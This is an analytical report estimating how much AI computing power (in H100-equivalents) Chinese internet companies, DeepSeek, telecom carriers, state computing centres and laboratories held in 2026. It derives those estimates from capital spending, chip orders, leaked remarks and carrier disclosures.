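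Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. It spent about 244 billion in the 18 months to September 2026, so at its latest pace it would spend the rest in less than a year.

ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts. The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026) reported in May that ByteDance planned to spend more than $30 billion (about 200 billion yuan) on AI infrastructure. A budget like this is weaker evidence than audited spending, because it may change and often covers more than chips. Epoch AI found this problem in a report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. At typical prices those chips would cost about $20 billion including networking, so the $40 billion may have covered other equipment or a later expansion.

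Baidu publishes accounts, but it has the same complication as Alibaba. Both companies get accelerators from their own chip units, and the cost to the group may be well below the market price.

### A worked example for Tencent

The example uses Tencent's capital spending of 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. The AI-server and accelerator shares are assumptions based on the evidence above. H20 prices are Epoch AI's range for 2025, converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. 910C prices were reported between January and September 2026. The low case uses the highest prices because they give the fewest chips.

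| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on AI servers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Accelerators' share of server cost | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Money spent on accelerators (billion yuan) | 13.2 | 20.6 | 29.6 |
| Price of an H20 (yuan) | 88,000 | 77,000 | 67,500 |
| Price of an Ascend 910C (yuan) | 110,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

In the middle case, accelerators account for 39% of capital spending, close to the shares implied for Meta and Microsoft. If Tencent had bought only 910Cs, the calculation would be:

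52.8 billion × 0.65 × 0.60 ÷ 100,000 = about 206,000 chips

| Purchase | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H20: chips | 150,000 | 268,000 | 438,000 |
| All H20: H100e | 22,000 | 40,000 | 66,000 |
| All 910C: chips | 120,000 | 206,000 | 328,000 |
| All 910C: H100e | 95,000 | 163,000 | 259,000 |
| Half the money on each: chips | 135,000 | 237,000 | 383,000 |
| Half the money on each: H100e | 59,000 | 101,000 | 162,000 |

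In the middle case, buying 910Cs gives Tencent about a quarter fewer chips than buying H20s but four times as many H100e. All the other inputs together change the result by a factor of slightly less than three, so knowing the mix of chips would improve the estimate more than knowing all the other inputs.

Assuming that all the chips are Ascends is also too vague. The same money would buy about 149,000 H100e of the 950PR at 70,000 yuan per chip, but only 42,000 H100e of the 950DT at 250,000 yuan per chip. H100e doesn't account for the faster memory that makes the 950DT so expensive.

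Buying only H20s or only 910Cs is unrealistic. Nvidia sold almost no accelerators to China in that quarter, so the H20 case only shows what the money would have bought under the earlier rules. The 206,000 910Cs would be nearly half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

A wider check also suggests that the formula overestimates the number of chips. In the same quarter, Alibaba spent about 68 billion yuan, and a quarter of ByteDance's annual budget would be about 50 billion. Converting all three companies' spending at the middle 910C rate gives about 530,000 H100e, but the middle projection for the whole mainland adds only about 300,000 a quarter from all sources. Some of the money must have gone on data centres abroad, other equipment or chips that give less computing power per yuan than the 910C.

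### What the accounts leave out or record late

The date of a purchase is uncertain because Tencent can book a server in one quarter and pay for it in another. In the third quarter of 2025, it recorded 13 billion yuan of capital spending but paid 20 billion. Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025) attributes the difference to the timing of server bills, which Tencent typically pays after 60 days. A year later, it recorded 81.4 billion but paid 65.1 billion, according to am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍*. Adding up several quarters removes most of this error. Tencent's purchases also won't exactly match Nvidia's or Huawei's sales because of delivery delays.

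Rented chips are a bigger gap. The B200s that Tencent rents in Japan, for example, would normally not appear in its capital spending. A company that rents an empty building spends a larger share of its capital spending on servers, which is partly why Epoch AI raised its estimate for Oracle.

Tencent has also started making large advance payments for computing power. Its free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was minus 13.8 billion yuan, but would have been plus 37.6 billion without these prepayments, so they came to about 51 billion. Figures in The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) imply another 86 billion in the third quarter. The prepayments for the two quarters slightly exceed the 134 billion yuan of capital spending that Tencent recorded in the same period.

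Tencent does not say how much of this money is for rented capacity and how much is for servers it will own. Rental seems more likely for much of it, because Tencent counts the payments as operating cash flow, while companies normally record equipment purchases as investment. If so, the formula misses a large part of the computing power Tencent uses. Any payments that are deposits on servers may appear again later as capital spending, in which case adding them now would count the same chips twice.

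Group accounts also combine spending in China with spending abroad. Tencent was using A100s and H100s in its overseas operations in late 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Those chips count as offshore compute, but Tencent's capital spending figure may include them along with its servers in China.

Grey-market prices can change the estimated number of chips as much as the choice of chip can. At Nvidia's planned price of $27,000 per H200, the middle case would buy Tencent about 113,000 of them. At the 6 million yuan that mainland sellers were asking for an eight-chip server in October 2026, Tencent's AI-server budget would buy about 46,000. There is no evidence that Tencent paid such prices, but any company that did would have far fewer chips than its spending suggests.

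### When money cannot buy the chips

The formula works best when a company can buy as many chips as it wants at a known price. China came closest to this in early 2025, when the H20 was legal. With the same middle shares and the prices and exchange rate of the time, Tencent's first-quarter capital spending of 27.5 billion yuan would have bought about 130,000 H20s. That is about a third of the roughly 400,000 that Nvidia delivered from February to April, a high but possible share for one of China's largest buyers.

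The same calculation fails two quarters later. It converts Tencent's capital spending of 13 billion yuan in July to September 2025 into more than 60,000 H20s, but Nvidia sold no H20s in China in those months.

Tencent's low capital spending in 2025 reflects the supply of chips and is a poor guide to how many it wanted. Management had said that capital spending would rise to the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue that year, but it was under 11% in the first nine months. Management then lowered its forecast for the year and blamed the availability of AI chips rather than a change in strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Tencent had enough money to spend more, with 102 billion yuan of net cash at the end of September (Tencent, 2025).

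Spending rose again as Chinese chipmakers delivered more. In May 2026, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company expected to invest much more in the second half of the year because domestic chips were arriving "month by month". This supports assuming that Tencent bought mostly domestic chips in late 2026. But part of the extra money went to higher prices. Tencent's quarterly spending grew about 2.5-fold between the first and third quarters, while Huawei's 910C and 950PR became 22–33% more expensive. If Tencent's other costs rose in line with those prices, the quantity it bought only about doubled.

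The link between capital spending and chips may weaken further in 2027. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026) reports that Tencent expects capital spending to stay near its peak through that year, but says it can no longer provide high-end GPUs abroad and its next model may take longer to develop. Nvidia's GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, or at most about 135,000 yuan per H100e. At the middle inputs, a server with 910Cs costs about 210,000 yuan per H100e. Each yuan Tencent moves from Blackwells abroad to 910Cs in China would therefore buy at least a third less computing power, with no change in its reported spending.

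## What ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the AI start-ups hold

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba probably each own between 100,000 and 500,000 H100e in mainland China, and the evidence is too thin to rank them. The start-ups that train some of China's best-known models have far fewer chips. DeepSeek, the best documented of them, had about 20,000 to 33,000 H100e in May 2026, if a leaked transcript is accurate.

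Epoch AI estimates the chips of each large American cloud company separately, but it groups all Chinese buyers together and leaves the split between them to future work. The ranges below are therefore rough estimates based on orders, deliveries and spending, not 90% intervals. They include chips a company owns but exclude capacity it rents.

| Company | Date | Chips owned (H100e) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
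| ByteDance | September 2026 | 100,000–500,000 | Low |
| Tencent | September 2026 | 100,000–500,000 | Low |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 100,000–500,000 | Very low |
| Baidu | September 2026 | 20,000–100,000 | Very low |
| DeepSeek | May 2026 | 20,000–33,000 | Low to medium |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | | No estimate, because it is unclear what they own | |

### Nvidia orders in 2024

The best figures for individual buyers cover 2024. Omdia, a technology consultancy, estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. Fortune (2024) ranks the two companies behind only Microsoft, which bought 485,000, and just ahead of Meta, which bought about 224,000.

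The ranking is very different in H100e because the Chinese figures include the much slower H20. If all 230,000 were H20s, each company got about 34,000 H100e, while Meta got about 224,000. Some of the chips may have been full-speed models for data centres abroad. If one in ten of a company's chips was an H100, its total would rise to about 54,000 H100e.

Omdia's chip count looks plausible. Together the two companies would have taken 460,000, nearly half of the 963,000 H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold to China in 2024. Tencent's share would have cost about 20 billion yuan, a quarter of its capital spending that year. But Omdia bases its estimates on capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information, so the comparison with Tencent's spending is not an independent check. Some chips ordered in late 2024 may also have arrived in 2025 or been blocked by the ban that April.

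Each company accounted for about 24% of Nvidia's legal sales to China in 2024. Assuming the same share in the other years gives each about 105,000 H100e from legal sales up to April 2025. Their shares in 2022 and 2023 may have been quite different, so 34,000 to 105,000 H100e is a reasonable range for either company's older Nvidia chips.

### Purchases in 2026

Spending suggests that the three largest companies bought similar amounts of AI accelerators in 2026. In the first nine months, Tencent's capital spending was about 166 billion yuan and Alibaba's was roughly 146 billion. ByteDance's planned AI budget for the year, scaled to nine months, is about 150 billion.

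The supply of chips limits what this money can have bought. In the middle projection for the mainland, about 900,000 H100e arrived in those nine months. The three companies can't have taken all of them, because DeepSeek, the telecom carriers and many others were buying too. If the three took two-thirds, which is a guess, and split it equally, each would have gained 200,000. An equal split of the whole supply would have given each 300,000.

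The top of the range for these companies is about 500,000 H100e, assuming 105,000 from older Nvidia chips, 100,000 from Chinese chips bought before 2026 and the full 300,000 from 2026. The 100,000 is another guess, equal to about a ninth of all Chinese chips supplied by the end of 2025. A central figure for each company might be about 300,000, but it depends more on the assumed shares than on anything known about the company.

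The largest known Nvidia order from these companies adds nothing to their holdings yet, because commercial deliveries are due to begin in early 2027 (dpa-AFX, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips*, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, but one of Reuters' sources said Nvidia might supply only 5–10% of the quantities requested, according to The Business Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three together.

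Chinese customers have together ordered over 6 million of these cards, but another source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of an order have reason to ask for more than they need. The orders may therefore exaggerate demand as well as future holdings.

### ByteDance

More separate reports describe ByteDance's purchases than those of the other internet companies. Adding them up gives 108,000 to 228,000 H100e.

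| Source of chips | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought up to April 2025 | 34,000 | 105,000 |
| H200s delivered by August 2026 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Iluvatar chips, 2026 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 55,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 108,000 | 228,000 |

The H200 row is the best documented. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) relays the Financial Times' report that each company had received 10,000 chips. The Iluvatar row covers two reports. In June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) described a plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips, and one of Reuters' sources later put the 2026 shipments at 100,000. The two numbers probably overlap, so the table doesn't add them.

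The Huawei row is the least reliable. It comes from a leaked transcript, as published by the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, of an investor meeting held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said the big internet companies were perhaps getting a hundred-odd thousand chips from Huawei, which could mean roughly 110,000 to 190,000. He was talking about other companies' supplies and may have been guessing.

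It is also unclear whether he meant that number for each company or for all of them combined. A per-company number fits better with Huawei's 2026 output, probably over a million chips, and with Tencent's spending, which in one quarter could have paid for about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs. If he meant the combined number, the low estimate of ByteDance's total would fall to between 50,000 and 90,000 H100e, depending on its share of the allocation. The conversion assumes the chips are Ascend 950s, which Epoch AI rates at about half an H100 each.

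ByteDance differs from the others mainly in how much computing power it uses abroad. The cluster that Oracle runs for it in Johor may have 500,000 to 750,000 H100e, more than ByteDance probably holds on the mainland. Those chips belong to Oracle or its suppliers, so they don't count as ByteDance's own.

### Tencent

The same method gives Tencent a low total of about 99,000 H100e: 34,000 from the 2024 Nvidia orders, 10,000 from H200s and 55,000 from Huawei. Tencent could also have bought about 130,000 H20s with its spending in early 2025. Adding the 230,000 from 2024 would make 360,000 H20s, or 54,000 H100e, which is well inside the range for its older Nvidia chips.

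Tencent's managers have said more about their GPU supply than most, but have not given a number. In late 2025 they described the company's reserves as sufficient, even as they cut the capital spending forecast because chips were hard to get. A year later they warned that a shortage of computing power could delay Tencent's next model. The 2025 statement may have meant only that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own models at the time, not that it had a large hoard, as is sometimes inferred. A hoard big enough to last would have made the later warning unnecessary.

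Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that both Tencent and ByteDance planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Under that plan, the growth in Tencent's holdings since then has added much more to its inference capacity than to its training capacity.

### Alibaba

Alibaba is harder to estimate because it designs chips, uses them and rents them out. Omdia's ranking implies that it ordered fewer than 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, or fewer than 34,000 H100e if they were H20s. It could have received far fewer, since ByteDance and Tencent left only about 500,000 H20s for all other buyers in China.

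Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had shipped about 70,500 H100e by the end of 2025. Alibaba's data centres held at most that much T-Head capacity at that date, since some chips may have gone to other buyers. A low case for Alibaba of about 105,000 H100e might include half of T-Head's shipments, 100,000 H20s and 55,000 H100e of Huawei chips. Only the T-Head part is based on evidence specific to Alibaba.

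Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it rents some of its chips to customers and can't use them all itself. If it owned 300,000 H100e and rented out 100,000, its own developers would have 200,000. Its holdings would still be 300,000, but a comparison with a company that keeps all its chips for its own use would need to use the 200,000 figure.

### Baidu

Baidu gets chips from its own chip unit, Kunlunxin, but these alone give it little computing power. All the chips Kunlunxin had shipped by the end of 2025 add up to 25,800 H100e, about the same as 172,000 H20s, and Baidu may have received only part of them.

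Baidu also has other suppliers. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman listed it among the developers that still relied mainly on Nvidia, and noted that Huawei had sent engineers to Baidu to help move training code to Huawei's software. Baidu may have come to rely more on Kunlunxin since H20 sales stopped, but its older accelerators apparently came from a mix of suppliers.

Export licences give a rough idea of the size of Baidu's stock relative to Tencent's. The US licensed 43,000 chips for Baidu, 29% of the 150,000 it licensed for Tencent. Applying that ratio to Tencent's central figure of 300,000 H100e gives about 86,000 for Baidu. The licences reflect what each company applied for, which may be quite different from what it already holds, so this estimate only helps to set the top of Baidu's range at about 100,000. The bottom, 20,000, is based on the assumption that Baidu kept most of Kunlunxin's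 chips.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek's own disclosures led many people to think it had very few chips. Its technical report on the V3 model described training on 2,048 H800s, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. The reported 2.788 million chip-hours would have taken those chips about 57 days.

But this covers only one training run. Allen pointed out in testimony to a congressional committee that it leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before. The 2,048 chips are therefore a minimum for the fleet in late 2024.

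Outside estimates were much higher. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, a figure that was already circulating. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total would be about 24,500 H100e. Nvidia disputed the claim about H100s, telling Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

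The leaked transcript suggests a smaller fleet in 2025. At the meeting, which OKDIARIO dates to 20 May 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents" and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. DeepSeek would then have had fewer than 10,000 before that spring, less than half of what SemiAnalysis' mix implies for January 2025. Part of the gap could be H20s that were ordered but never arrived, or chips that SemiAnalysis counted as shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek.

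Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported the same 20,000 from meeting minutes, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the figures at the time. There is some reason to think the transcript is genuine. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused a later fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either. The transcript also contains apparent speech-recognition errors, but 20,000 appears twice, so a simple mishearing is unlikely.

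Even if the transcript is genuine, the number is inexact. Liang was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed money for chips, so he had a reason to stress how few it had. He also didn't define "H-equivalent". The table counts each one as one H100e, which is far too high if he meant the H20.

Cunningham's estimates make it plausible that DeepSeek serves its customers with a fleet of only around 20,000 H100e, although they can't rule out a larger one. He estimates demand for its paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He calculates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the small V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro.

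The figure of 16,000 Ascends also comes from the transcript, where Liang gave it as Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek. It is unclear whether any had arrived by May or were already counted in the 20,000. They would equal about 8,000 H100e if they were 950s, or 13,000 if they were 910Cs. Adding the larger figure to the 20,000 gives 33,000, the top of the range.

The origin of the recent chips is also unclear. Liang expected the next deliveries to be almost all Nvidia, but Nvidia had stopped selling H20s to China a year earlier and had not yet delivered any H200s. New Nvidia chips that reached DeepSeek in the spring of 2026 must therefore have come through resellers or gone to a site abroad. If they are on the mainland, the national total already includes them under legal imports or smuggling.

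DeepSeek's fleet has probably grown since May. Liang said that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for his purchasing team. That sum would buy about 27,000 chips at October's asking price for H200 servers. Added to the existing fleet and all of the Huawei allocation, those chips could have given DeepSeek up to about 60,000 H100e by the end of the year, or more if it found cheaper chips.

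DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would add 81,000 H100e, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected the first training chips from Huawei no earlier than the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

The price of the order is also in doubt. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) puts it at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. At the latest reported price of 250,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 40 billion yuan, about four-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. DeepSeek may have negotiated a large discount or may take delivery over several years.

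### Moonshot, Z.ai and the problem of tenants

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, clearly has access to thousands of accelerators. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory complete the main training run for Kimi K3 in about five days. At two to three H100e per chip, 5,600 to 8,300 H100e would need about 90 days to do the same work. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a model, so all of the development would take at least 7,000 to 10,000 H100e a full year. Cunningham had to assume the amount of training data, and real clusters are less efficient than the estimate implies.

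Serving users takes additional chips. After K3's launch, Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (Bajarin, 2026). A company could run short like this whether it rented or owned its servers.

Adding a start-up's rented capacity to the holdings of the company it rents from counts the same chips twice. Suppose Alibaba owned 300,000 H100e and rented 10,000 of them to Moonshot. Counting by owner would give Alibaba 300,000 and Moonshot zero, while counting by user would give Alibaba 290,000 and Moonshot 10,000. The total is 300,000 either way, but adding Moonshot's rented 10,000 to Alibaba's 300,000 would make it 310,000.

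A reasonable rule is to list chips under a start-up only when there is evidence that it bought them. DeepSeek qualifies because Liang said it had built all its clusters itself. It is safer to assume that the chips used by Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are already in a cloud provider's total. The same applies to the more than 50,000 domestic accelerators that Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0, since training on them does not prove that Meituan owns them.

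If this assumption is wrong for Moonshot, the list of owners omits perhaps 10,000 H100e, about 0.3% of the mainland stock. The national total would not change, because it is estimated from sales and production. But the error would affect judgments of how easily Moonshot could lose access to its chips.

Traffic to a start-up's models can also be a misleading measure of its fleet. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, and Liang mentioned that Tencent deploys them for its own users. Tencent needs its own or rented chips to do this, so an estimate of DeepSeek's fleet based on every token its models produce would include chips that belong to Tencent and other companies.

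## What the telecom carriers, state computing centres and laboratories hold

State-owned companies and public bodies probably own between 120,000 and 600,000 H100e in mainland China as of mid-2026, or roughly 5–23% of the mainland stock. The three telecom carriers' holdings are the best documented because the carriers publish their AI capacity twice a year, while the figures for the other owners are mostly guesses.

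| Holder | Owner | Source of money | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom carriers | Listed companies with state-owned parents | Company revenue and borrowing | The carriers |
| Local intelligent computing centres | City governments, state-owned enterprises or technology companies | Local subsidies and company investment | Usually a technology company or state-owned enterprise |
| National supercomputing centres | Central and local government | Public research and local budgets | The centre itself |
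| State laboratories, such as Peng Cheng in Shenzhen | Central and local government | Public research and local budgets | The laboratory, often with company partners |

These groups overlap. A carrier may run a centre that a city paid for, so adding up each holder's claims can count the same chips twice.

### The carriers' reported capacity

China Mobile is the largest of the three. According to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026), a state-owned parent holds about 69% of its shares, and the company had 112.7 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of June. This is a 16-bit figure, so the conversion used for the national total gives about 114,000 H100e.

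China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives 70.8 EFLOPS for the company's own capacity, and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives "over 45". Neither company states the precision. If the figures are 8-bit rather than 16-bit ratings, they represent half as many H100e.

| Carrier | End of 2025 (EFLOPS) | June 2026 (EFLOPS) | June 2026, H100e at 16 bits | H100e if rated at 8 bits | What the figure covers |
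|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | 114,000 | (states 16 bits) | Owned and rented |
| China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | 72,000 | 36,000 | Owned |
| China Unicom | 45 | over 45 | 46,000 | 23,000 | Not stated |
| Total | 183.5 | about 228.5 | about 230,000 | about 170,000 | |

China Telecom's end-of-2025 figure comes from Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026), and China Unicom's comes from an April 2026 company filing. At the end of 2025, the carriers together had just under 12% of the 1,590 EFLOPS that officials reported for the whole country.

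### Owned, rented and merely connected

China Telecom makes the clearest distinction between its own chips and those owned by others. Its scheduling platform, Xirang, lets customers use computing power from many owners through one system. The company reports more than 118.8 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" capacity, of which about 48 EFLOPS, or 40%, belongs to others. Counting all of this capacity as China Telecom's would overstate its holdings by about 49,000 H100e, which should be counted under their actual owners.

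The connected capacity has hardly grown. *China Telecom Co Ltd 2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures* gives a combined figure of 91 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which leaves 45 EFLOPS for other owners. Nearly all the growth since then has come from China Telecom's own capacity.

China Mobile's figure of 92.5 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is harder to use because it combines capacity the company built with capacity it rents, and the company doesn't publish the split. The 29.2 EFLOPS it reported for the end of 2024 covered only self-built capacity, so some of the apparent tripling probably comes from including rented chips.

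If the 2024 equipment is still in service, China Mobile owns at least 30,000 H100e. It can't own more than 114,000 unless the report understates its capacity. Adding the other two carriers' capacity, treated as 8-bit in the low case and 16-bit in the high case, gives 90,000 to 230,000 H100e for all three.

### Checking the figures against tenders and spending

According to the investor site LongPort, China Mobile awarded contracts worth more than 5 billion yuan in a tender for AI inference equipment for 2025 and 2026. About 3.4 billion went on equipment that uses CANN, Huawei's software, which means Ascend chips. Just over 1.7 billion went on "CUDA ecosystem" equipment, which could mean Nvidia chips or Chinese chips that run programs written for Nvidia's software.

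The published results give prices but not the number of cards, so the chip count has to be estimated from them. At the earlier estimate of 210,000 yuan per H100e for a server with 910Cs, the Huawei part of the tender would come to about 16,000 H100e. The CUDA part would add 8,000 at the same rate, or only 2,000 if the cards were H20s. The whole tender comes to about 18,000 to 24,000 H100e.

China Mobile's reported capacity rose by about 84,000 H100e between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Even if suppliers had delivered everything in the tender by June, it would account for at most 29% of that increase. The rest would have to come from other purchases and the change in what China Mobile counts. The tender is more useful as evidence of the hardware mix, with two-thirds of the money going to Huawei equipment.

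China Telecom's spending is easier to reconcile with its capacity. It added 24.8 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, or about 25,000 H100e if measured at 16 bits. At 210,000 yuan each, that would cost 5.3 billion yuan, about 16% of its capital spending of 32.4 billion. An 8-bit rating would imply half that cost, which is also plausible, so we can't tell from the accounts which rating the company used.

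China Telecom's clusters don't settle the question either. The company says it has built four, each with 10,000 GPUs, using a mixture of chips. If all 40,000 were 910Bs, they would equal 11,000 to 16,000 H100e, and if all were 910Cs, about 32,000. Either total could be part of the 36,000 to 72,000 H100e that the company may own.

China Unicom's figure is the least reliable. The company spent 8.9 billion yuan on computing power in the first half of 2026, 37% of its 24.1 billion yuan of capital spending. That would have bought about 42,000 H100e if all of it had gone to 910C servers. But the capacity it reported in August was "over 45" EFLOPS, almost the same as the 45 it had reported in April. Much of the money may have gone to buildings, power and networks, or the August figure may have been out of date.

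### Local intelligent computing centres

Local centres are much harder to count. Tao reports that more than 30 cities are developing them, led by technology companies and state-owned enterprises. The central government encourages cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, and local governments help to pay. A centre can therefore receive public money without the city owning its chips.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of China's data-centre policy, reports that there were 60 intelligent computing centres in 2023. No public list gives the number of accelerators in each. If each centre had between 0.5 and 5 EFLOPS at 16 bits, or about 640 to 6,400 Ascend 910Cs, the 60 centres would hold 30,000 to 300,000 H100e in total. The 0.5 and 5 EFLOPS figures are guesses, and the number of centres has almost certainly grown since 2023.

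Investment in the national programme suggests that the upper end is generous. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan for eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Hanso reports that the hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by August 2024. Even if all that money had gone on 910C servers at the later price, it would have bought only about 207,000 H100e. Much of it must have gone on other things, since many western sites still concentrate on storage and general-purpose computing. But the figure excludes later investment and any investment in cities outside the hubs.

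A site in the national programme doesn't necessarily belong to the state. DeepSeek's R1 model was running in the programme's Wuhu cluster by early 2025, but this doesn't show who owned the chips. Some local centres may have idle chips, which still count towards their holdings.

### Supercomputing centres

China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023. Their main machines usually run scientific simulations, such as weather forecasts and models of airflow, rather than AI. These simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much less precision, and accelerators get most of their speed from 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

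Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, was the world's fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list in 2016 and 2017, with a peak speed of about 0.125 EFLOPS at 64 bits. Its Chinese processors have no fast 16-bit mode, so for AI it is equivalent to roughly 126 H100s, and probably fewer in practice.

One exception is TaihuLight's successor, which researchers reported in 2022 had trained very large AI models at just over 1 EFLOPS, about what 2,500 H100s would deliver at 40% utilisation. Its processors aren't the kind of accelerator that chip-sales estimates count, so the national total excludes them. Another is the centre in Zhengzhou, which uses Hygon accelerators. The national total includes these, but all the Hygon chips ChinaTalk counts through 2025 equal less than 27,000 H100e, and many of them went elsewhere. A range of 1,000 to 30,000 H100e for the supercomputing centres therefore covers even an unlikely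 concentration of Hygon chips.

### State laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory is the best-known public laboratory with a large AI system. Its Cloud Brain II, which dates from 2020, has 4,096 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 chips and a 16-bit speed of about 1 EFLOPS, or only about 1,000 H100e. Huawei and the laboratory used half of the chips to train the PanGu-α language model in 2021.

The laboratory may now have a much larger system. An "ultra-large-scale" domestic computing project for Pengcheng Cloud Brain, in which China Telecom took part, won a national science prize for 2025. China Unicom reports winning the same class of prize for work on very large domestic computing systems, probably the same project. Neither company gives the number of chips. Because the carriers were involved, their totals may already include some of the hardware.

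A cluster of 10,000 910Cs would equal about 7,900 H100e, so five such clusters at different laboratories would add about 40,000. The range for state laboratories is therefore 1,000 to 40,000 H100e, where the low end is Cloud Brain II alone. C4ADS found only a few dozen restricted Nvidia chips in university contracts, so ordinary university purchases would probably hardly change this range.

### The rule against foreign chips

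Since late 2025, government guidance has apparently required new state-funded centres to use Chinese accelerators. The guidance applies to new data-centre projects that have received any state money, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Regulators also ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

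The report relies on two unnamed sources. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the rule as in force with no end date. However, the entry has the same date as the report and does not independently confirm it.

The rule affects who holds which chips more than the national total. An unfinished centre that has to remove its H20s can sell them to a private company, which keeps them in the mainland stock. Completed centres can apparently keep theirs. State holdings will therefore shift towards Chinese chips over time, while the foreign chips that still enter the country go mainly to private buyers.

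How having to choose Huawei chips affects a public centre depends on the work it does. As in the Tencent example, the same money buys about four times as many H100e in 910Cs as in H20s, but almost 40% less total memory bandwidth. Even after the earlier discount for training on Huawei chips, the centre would have at least twice the training capacity on paper that it would have with H20s. The loss is clearer for a centre that could otherwise have bought H200s at Nvidia's planned price. A million yuan would buy 5.5 H100e of H200s or 7.9 H100e of 910Cs, but the discount would reduce the 910Cs to about 4 to 4.7 H100e for training.

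Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large facilities that use domestic chips, according to Tao. The subsidies help offset the cost of running Huawei's systems, which consume more power.

It is unclear whether the rule covers the carriers when they spend their own revenue. China Mobile's CUDA contracts don't show whether it does, because suppliers may have filled them with Chinese chips.

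### Whether the state holds most of the compute

The ranges for the four public groups add up as follows:

| Public holder, mid-2026 | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom carriers | 90,000 | 230,000 |
| Local intelligent computing centres | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| National supercomputing centres | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| State laboratories | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | about 120,000 | about 600,000 |

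The five private companies with estimates in the previous section (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek) have between 340,000 and 1.6 million H100e together. At middle values of about 1 million for these companies and 300,000 for the four public groups, the companies hold around three times as much. The two ranges overlap, so the public groups could hold more, but only if their holdings are near the top of their ranges and the companies' are near the bottom.

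Even if the state held more compute than five companies do, it would still not hold most of China's. The middle projection puts the mainland stock at about 2.6 million H100e in mid-2026, so a majority would be about 1.3 million, more than twice the high estimate for the public groups. The middle estimates also leave about 1.3 million H100e without an identified owner, and the state would need to own over three-quarters of these to reach a majority.

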